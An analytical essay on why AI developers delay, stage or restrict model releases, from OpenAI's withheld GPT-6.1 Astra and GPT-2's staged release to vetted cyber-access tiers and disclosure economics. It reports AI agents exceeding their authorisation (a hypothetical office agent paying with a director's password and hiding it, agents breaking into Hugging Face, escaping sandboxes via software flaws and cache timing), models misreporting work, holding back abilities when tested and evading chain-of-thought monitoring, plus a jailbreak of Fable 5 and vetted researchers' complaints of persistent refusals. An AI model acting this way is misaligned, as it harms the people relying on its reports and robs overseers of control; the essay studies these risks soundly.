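On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the difficulty of keeping a model within scope without making it lazy, meaning too quick to give up. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* also reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

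Suppose the firm's office agent ran on this model and came across an invoice above its payment limit. A lazy agent would stop without telling anyone. An overly persistent one might use the director's saved password to pay it, then report only that it had paid all the invoices. Misusing the password and hiding it are worse together than either would be alone, because the bookkeeper relies on the report to find out whether something went wrong.

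Restricting a few hacking abilities would not have solved this, because the problem could appear in any long task for any honest customer. A capability threshold could not have settled whether to hold the system back either, since OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and was already selling it.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 has the same faults. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

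That is close to one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1. However, these findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did, but still somewhat worse than GPT-6. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Outsiders cannot tell which without results for GPT-6.1.

### When a test cannot rule a danger out

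A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry out that attack, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the testers may have used the wrong tools or stopped too early. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold when it was unsure. In 2025, it took a precautionary approach to GPT-5 despite lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy of OpenAI's text at ConductAtlas. It handled Astra the same way in August.

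This protects against underestimating a model, but it makes the threshold less useful for deciding when to release one. As models improve, developers will rule out fewer dangers, so more models will get the strict treatment. The decision then depends mainly on whether the safeguards are good enough, and tests of safeguards have the same weakness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models face a difficult or impossible task and have a chance to attack something outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its commercial safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The National CIO Review gives 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to reach decoy targets, which may be a different count or a different version of the test. Yet Astra attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software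 in independent simulations, so a model that passes a test based on the last incident can still fail one based on a different situation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and never breaks the rules in those. Then

measured rate of violations = true rate × (1 − r).

If the true violation rate were 5 percent and the model recognised 90 percent of the tests (both invented figures), the measured rate would be 0.5 percent. A tester who ran 100 trials would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no violations.

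OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being tested than it found for GPT-6 Astra. It has the same concern about GPT-6 Cyber, which has a Critical cybersecurity rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave the model to a few vetted customers in November. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* says the model overstepped its limits in under 1 percent of tests. OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble real work so that models are less likely to recognize them.

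Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it is planning something forbidden. This check is becoming less reliable too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was even better at evading this monitoring.

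Outside testers provide a partial check, but their results don't always agree with the developer's. On Zvi's reading of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model held back its abilities when it detected that it was being tested. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap, and the results alone do not show which explanation is right.

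### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

Testing such a model with its safeguards on shows little about the risk, because users can remove them. OpenAI therefore acted as an attacker would and tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning. It trained the model to carry out relevant biology tasks with the help of web browsing, and trained it on hacking challenges in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The altered model still did worse in both subjects than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the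 High level in each. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially increase what people could already do.

This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses, and it gave OpenAI a concrete reason to release the weights. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with the methods and tools of 2025. Someone with the weights can apply a better training method years later, and OpenAI won't be able to undo the release.

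### Danger inside the company

Withholding a model from customers does not reduce the risks of training, testing and using it inside the company, where it may run without the safeguards of a released product. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Axios, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had switched them off for testing.

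OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the break-in and the early results for Astra as the reasons for slowing development. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Meanwhile, staff strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

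OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error on the 20th and gained limited internet access. The company halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source components and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents that passed information between isolated environments through timing differences in a processor's cache, without a network connection or shared file.

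Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, and agents now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is weaker than saying no route exists. Still, the second pause led to specific repairs, including patches and tighter network restrictions. The pause also suggests that the August measures had left gaps.

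A model can do damage inside the company that develops it without reaching the internet. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. The system card describes how a research model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Any of these could look like ordinary work and still weaken the safety measures of future models. Delaying the public release would not prevent this if staff kept using the model for research.

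A long delay also widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* says a wide gap might help against misuse if it keeps defenders ahead. But if the worst misuse will come from technologies invented by much more advanced AI, how society handles the whole transition will matter more than particular cyber defences, and the essay counts this as a reason against delay.

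### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays at once, including a six-week delay to the pretraining of a model that does not exist yet. Some press reports combined the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. A CNN report carried by Scripps News keeps the two decisions separate.

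| Decision | What has to wait | Anthropic's reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone pretraining of the next model | The start of its training | Securing model weights and improving alignment work | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Hold back some launches | Customers' access to new models | Its misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
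| Delay full internal deployment of one model | Wider use by Anthropic's own staff and systems | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Try out a waiting period | Use of a new model in research to improve later ones | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves itself | 14 days for each model that "advances the frontier" |

A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Better classifiers would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but they would do little about a model that oversteps its task while helping with legitimate work. The limit on internal deployment deals with that risk inside Anthropic.

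Amodei describes the pretraining delay as proactive and says no security incident, or credible concern about one, led to it. Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work during the six-week delay, and may extend it if it is not satisfied with the results by January. Unlike a pause late in training, this delay lets the company improve its defences before it has a more capable model to contain.

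The 14-day wait is a much smaller step. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during it, so they lose only what the new one would have added in two weeks. The wait gives testers a little time to notice a fault before the model starts to influence its successors. But the GPT-6.2 card describes damage that could pass for ordinary work, and two weeks may not be long enough to find it.

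### Are these announcements advertising?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is. On 3 September, two days after calling Astra Critical, OpenAI introduced it as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" and advertised a perfect score on a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's November announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading. Some prominent people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, on "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, who thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic". Neither man is quoted accusing the developers of advertising, and Huang's company earns more when AI companies keep expanding.

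An announcement can attract customers and still be true, so a commercial motive is little help in judging whether it is. There is evidence for Astra's hacking ability beyond OpenAI's advertising, since OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can check them. Advertising is a poor explanation for the GPT-6.1 announcement, because few customers would want an office agent that exceeds its authority and describes its work inaccurately, and because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell.

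Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to judge. It sets the company back against its competitors but takes no existing product off the market, and Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. Customers cannot see whether the company has really held off training that would have begun in November.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an organisation for AI standards, made a related criticism of the summer pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its own employees have. If the evaluators are also allowed to see and publish enough other information, they could check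 whether the delay is real and whether the company uses the time as it promised.

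## Releasing in stages: from GPT-2 to vetted access

A developer has several options between keeping a model to itself and giving it to everyone. It can release a weaker version first, or block the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. It can spread the release over months and look for misuse between steps. It can also give selected users access before the public. Most staged releases combine these methods.

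Releasing a weaker version first limits what people can do with it, but only until another developer releases something stronger. Waiting between stages helps only if the developer can see misuse when it happens. Restricting access to vetted users requires telling defenders from attackers, and both often ask a model the same questions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research into a system's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

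### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could write a coherent page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. It also sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

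OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In May it planned to release larger versions to the public one at a time and to give selected researchers early access to the two largest so they could study them.

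| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million (first given as 117 million) | February | |
| 355 million (first given as 345 million) | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million (first given as 762 million) | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The scores come from one of the partners, Cornell University, which asked people how credible they found the text. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the version before it, and OpenAI took this small gain as a reason to release the model. But the last two gains together came to 0.84 points, so comparing each version only with the one before can hide a larger change. In another Cornell study, 72 percent of one group found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles, much as a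 propagandist would.

A second partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each. Two universities studied the model's biases and whether software could recognise its writing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of text from the full model, which sounds better than it is. Suppose that one post in 100 on a website is machine-written, and that the detector is right about 95 percent of both kinds of post. Among 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so only

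95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent

of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy the share would be 91 percent. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least that accuracy.

### The copies

Withholding a model limits its use only until somebody else builds one like it. OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model.

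Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling were among those who replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted code from GROVER, a text generator whose makers had withheld their own largest versions, and published a full-size model while OpenAI was still withholding the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they valued the computing at about 50,000 dollars and argued that such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text.

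Connor Leahy kept his copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 private. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he trained a model of the same size in about a week, on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. Tests showed that his copy was weaker than the original, but his *Addendum* explains that releasing it could still have some effect and would undermine his argument for caution.

Other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

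### Was the fear misplaced, or did the delay work?

With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases.

Critics could read this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. EFF, a digital-rights group, had objected in 2019 to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of GROVER, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In 2024 Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, compared such forecasts to betting on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's warning against using imagined future risks to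 justify present policy.

Defenders of the delay can attribute the same absence of misuse partly to OpenAI's caution. Spammers had only weaker versions for most of 2019, while researchers used the time to build detectors and study propaganda.

The record cannot decide between these readings, because both predict it. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(no misuse seen | GPT-2 was harmless) ÷ P(no misuse seen | the delay prevented harm).

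Suppose the first probability is 95 percent and the second 90 percent (both invented). Someone who started out 50 percent confident that GPT-2 was harmless would end up 51 percent confident. OpenAI could also have missed a lot of misuse, since a spammer has no reason to say which program wrote the message. It reported its finding when it released the full model, so the finding doesn't cover what people did with that model afterwards. A comparison group without access to the model would help, but there isn't one, because anyone in the world can download public weights on the day they appear.

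The effect on other developers is easier to see. Besides GROVER's makers, Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published its text generator only in a size that matched the versions of GPT-2 and GROVER already public. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Such an example could be useful even if GPT-2 itself was not dangerous.

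### From sending weights to lending access

Each of GPT-2's four releases was permanent, because OpenAI published the weights. In 2020, the company kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let approved customers send requests to its servers. The researcher Toby Shevlane later called this approach structured access. The developer decides who may use the hosted model and for what, and can monitor how they use it. Outside researchers have less independence under this approach, because they can run only the experiments that the developer permits.

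Meta tried something in between with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023. It vetted applicants and sent the weights to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted a public download link. Once Meta had sent out the weights, it could not control what recipients did with them. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a similar leak in 2022. Its developer first released a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after that first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

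### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic used structured access for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, restricting the model to users it selected. On 7 April it announced that about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, could use the model to secure their own software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*).

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from more than 15 countries and included industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A firm like the one with the office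 agent would not meet that standard, but it would benefit if the makers of its PDF library did.

Anthropic did not think this was enough. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools, and expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But a general release would require safeguards that stop misuse without blocking too much legitimate work. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not built such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

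A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model with extra guardrails, to the public. Vetted users got the less restricted version, Mythos 5. It is not clear what had changed during the week.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an export licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models to be sure of complying. An ordinary account does not show whether its owner is American, so blocking only foreign users in one evening would presumably have been hard.

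The government acted after Amazon warned of a jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Amazon, one of the first companies to receive Mythos Preview, had reportedly found a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) adds that other companies had given similar warnings.

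Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and replied that other public models had similar weaknesses. That may be true, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do without its guardrails. The same jailbreak gives an attacker more on a model that is much better at breaking into networks. Anthropic's reply would be stronger if the jailbreaks unlocked only things that other public models could already do, but no account of the dispute gives enough technical detail to check this.

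The two models came back in steps:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Reuters reports that the government will let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 28 June | Start date given for that access, which reportedly covered about 100 organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
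| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5 stays limited to vetted US organisations |

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he says Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on how it releases future ones, and report malicious activity.

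Withdrawing the models under the order left the defenders Mythos 5 was meant for without it for about two weeks, and defenders outside the United States had to wait longer than American ones. GPT-2's staged release never had this drawback.

### The access programmes compared

Anthropic widened access again in August by adding Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its tool for scanning code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had removed some restrictions on weaker models for security teams. The merged programme has three tiers.

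OpenAI's vetted access began as Trusted Access for Cyber, which blocked fewer requests from users who had proved their identity. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A red team is a group that an organisation permits to attack it in order to find weaknesses.

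| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Main checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity, multi-factor login, frequent replacement of keys | Anthropic, normally in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations with a professional testing team, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also evidence of skill, background checks, phishing-resistant login | Anthropic, normally in two weeks |
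| Anthropic, Specialized | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | The most dangerous kinds of test | Also single sign-on and company-managed devices | Anthropic, with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it | Identity, monitoring, legal statements, hardware keys for individuals | OpenAI |
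| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations whose work includes writing exploits or red teaming | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less | The same | OpenAI |

OpenAI's two tiers show that a request can fail for two reasons. Filters around the model may block it, or the model may decline it because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the filters but leaves the training. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. One request was for a program that gets past the password prompts on an Apple computer and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both thieves and testers working with the owner's permission might want such a program.

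The more restricted model can be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote better exploits than Sol in one of OpenAI's tests, but was worse at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. People who mainly want to find and fix flaws in their own code may therefore lose little by staying in the Blue tier.

### How a tier works

Suppose a volunteer who maintains the PDF library wants to use Mythos 5.1 to find out whether a reported crash is exploitable. She can apply for Defense Access as an individual if she has a paid Claude plan. She has to describe her work and photograph her passport, and may also have to take a live selfie for Anthropic to compare with the passport. Someone who applies on behalf of a company also has to give its legal name, address and registration number.

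After approving someone, Anthropic also wants to be sure that later logins come from the same person. A one-time code from a phone gives weak protection, because the user might type it into a convincing fake login page, whose owner could use it immediately. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires a login method that resists this attack. A hardware key, for example, ties its response to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September.

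Software that calls the model usually identifies itself with an API key, which works like a long password. Defense users may have API keys that expire within seven days until 15 December, and none after that. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would stay valid for another three and a half days on average. Attackers with ARTEX have broken in within hours, so changing keys weekly limits how long a thief can use one but doesn't prevent the damage.

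Anthropic still prohibits approved users at every tier from using its models for extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. By default, it also retains users' data so that staff can examine requests that automatic checks have flagged. An exemption from this retention protects an organisation's secrets but leaves Anthropic less to examine if an employee uses the models to commit a crime.

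Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation. An organisation that uses the programme through Anthropic's console automatically loses access in all its workspaces if it exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, until it is back under that limit.

### Where the checks fail

Phishing-resistant login does not stop an attacker who takes over the maintainer's computer after she has logged in, because her session is already open and the requests come from the right machine. Monitoring might flag questions about a bank's servers, but an attacker who asks about PDF files would look much like her. Organisations also have to "attest" that they have many of the security controls, which is weaker than having somebody inspect them.

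Harm can also occur when the user is honest. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that a model may act in ways nobody intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running without their usual filters, and a hardware key does not prevent that kind of conduct. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak users isolate their agents and have a separate check review risky actions before they run. It strongly encourages this review for users of its coding agent but does not require it.

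Users approved for these programmes still have some legitimate work blocked. Anthropic tells its users to expect this while it adjusts its safeguards. OpenAI's earlier security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests, and vetted researchers complained of persistent refusals. Testing firms may wait longest for access, because high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. A small firm without the usual industry credentials has to show at least a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who started a firm less than a year ago would not meet the registration requirement.

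Small open-source projects are better off than they were under Glasswing, because their maintainers can now apply instead of waiting to be picked. They still have to pay, since free accounts do not qualify and the cheapest paid plan offers Mythos models only for extra usage credits. Anthropic's credits for open-source security may cover that cost for some, but they do not help a pseudonymous contributor who will not send a passport to an American company. Individuals also cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier, although OpenAI accepts them for Daybreak Red.

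### Two companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI now decide who may use some of the strongest tools for defending software. Both sell these tools, and applicants may include their competitors, their critics and their competitors' customers. The first group given access to Mythos Preview included some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic can defend that choice because a flaw in those companies' software endangers a great many people. But organisations with large security departments got the best help first, while a town's water company had to wait until at least June.

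The companies mainly reply that the restrictions are temporary and that they are loosening them. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and published an application process in October. OpenAI says it wants to give trusted defenders everywhere access to its best models. These steps address the complaint about numbers better than the one about power. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its programme try again after seven days, for example, but it still makes the decision itself.

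CNA reports that existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic says this tier is reserved for testing the most critical systems and that most infrastructure operators working on defence do not need it. Some early partners may therefore keep freer access than a newcomer could get for the same work. A company could reasonably trust partners it has worked with for six months, but they have this advantage because the company selected them first.

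Governments could choose who gets access instead, and in June 2026 the US government partly did. It decided which organisations regained Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", and Altman objected to the government picking customers. A European electricity company might object that US officials, who do not answer to European voters, could refuse its red team a tool for testing its own grid. The US government already takes part in every review for Anthropic's Specialized tier.

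*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board was meant to protect outside auditors, who might hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer could take their access away. The same protection would matter to a security firm that wanted to report a jailbreak in the model it depends on. A testing company with a dozen employees and a Red Team licence would take a larger risk by reporting one than Amazon would.

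## What a delay buys, and for whom

Vetted access gives chosen defenders time with a model that attackers do not have. The value of that time depends on how much the defenders fix and how soon attackers find a comparable model. Economists first studied this kind of problem for single software flaws, and two 2026 papers extend that work to the release of whole AI models.

### Why the best deadline lies between zero and never

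*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The software's maker decides when to release a patch. Rushing costs the maker money, while its customers suffer much of the damage from a late patch, so the maker tends to take longer than would be best for everyone. The public body can get the patch released sooner by shortening the secrecy period.

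Suppose the makers of the PDF library need at least four weeks to write a patch and would take twelve if nobody pressed them. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who find it themselves do one unit of damage a week. Once it is public, attackers do ten units a week until the patch comes out. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that everyone installs the patch at once.)

| When the flaw becomes public | When the patch comes out | Damage before the patch |
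|---|---|---|
| At once | Week 4 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| After 2 weeks | Week 4 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 22 |
| After 4 weeks | Week 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Never | Week 12 | 12 × 1 = 12 |

Publishing a flaw at once does the most damage because the software makers cannot work any faster. Permanent secrecy does less damage, but it lets them take twelve weeks. The best deadline is the shortest one they can meet. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that more time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. These workarounds can still raise the total cost by leaving users who lack them worse off.

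Data on real patches support the idea that the threat of publication makes companies hurry. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. An earlier patch doesn't always make users safer, because attackers can use a published flaw until the patch is released. The data are also twenty years old. The threat can hurry a company that has put off the work, but volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle can't work any faster.

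A later model, in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), includes users who may not install the patch. Canann concludes that revealing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when attackers can find zero-days easily. They would then find the flaw anyway, so secrecy protects nobody, whereas if the search is hard, the update mainly reveals a flaw they would have missed. AI models make the search easier. Landolt and colleagues conclude that secrecy about individual flaws will stop giving defenders a lead, and that their only remaining lead will come from having a better AI model than the attackers.

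### A game in which the developer moves first

In the race that Landolt and colleagues describe, the developer decides beforehand which AI model each side has, and so how likely each step is to succeed. It can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender W weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both for the whole 48 weeks of the game. Only the second choice gives the two sides different models. The developer picks whichever option maximises

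defender's welfare − c × weeks withheld from the attacker,

where c is what each week of delay costs the developer.

The success rates come from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Landolt and colleagues had it play five kinds of security expert, gave it benchmark results and system cards, and averaged its estimates for five models. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the attacker's two steps and the defender's four gives these average times for a single flaw:

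| Model that both sides use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides a better model barely helped the defender. When the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. (One unit of welfare is the damage from a week's attack when nobody has the patch.) When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. This is because the defender ships the patch after 10.2 weeks on average, while the attacker needs 11.7 weeks (see table).

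The first result arose because, in GPT-5.1's estimates, models after GPT-4o improved more at building exploits than at writing and testing patches. Landolt and colleagues attribute it to the defender's longer path, but that path was just as long with GPT-4o, when the defender was faster on average. With different estimates, giving everyone a better model might have helped the defender.

The best head start for the release of Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when there are two flaws. Compared with an immediate public release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before the public received the more restricted Fable 5.

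### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Nobody outside a developer knows how much a week of delay costs it. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one that makes a mid-length window best, so their 24-week result partly reflects that choice. The result also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, whereas Anthropic's scans have produced tens of thousands of candidates. Landolt and colleagues say that their calibration supports early access for defenders, but not a precise duration.

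That conclusion may be less robust than it looks. The researchers varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four upgrades from one model to the next, and some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases. But they varied the rates only as much as the five "experts" disagreed, and all five were GPT-5.1 with different instructions. If one overestimates how quickly AI can get a patch finished, the others probably do too. GPT-5.1 also had to convert scores on set tasks into weekly odds of finding or fixing a flaw in real software, and nobody has checked those odds against real patching.

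The outcome depends most on the rates for writing and testing patches, the steps where defenders rely most on people. Suppose Mythos Preview helps the defender find flaws faster, but maintainers write and test patches no faster than with Opus 4.6. The defender then ships a patch after 11.8 weeks on average, by which time an attacker using Opus 4.6 typically has an exploit (11.7 weeks), so early access would have given the defender almost no benefit. This is a realistic worry because the flaws Anthropic has reported have been patched slowly.

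The attacker in the game also cannot get the new model, or anything like it, before the window closes, which is a strong assumption over five and a half months.

### Who is actually delayed

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them about the same capability. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while a volunteer maintainer usually has fewer options.

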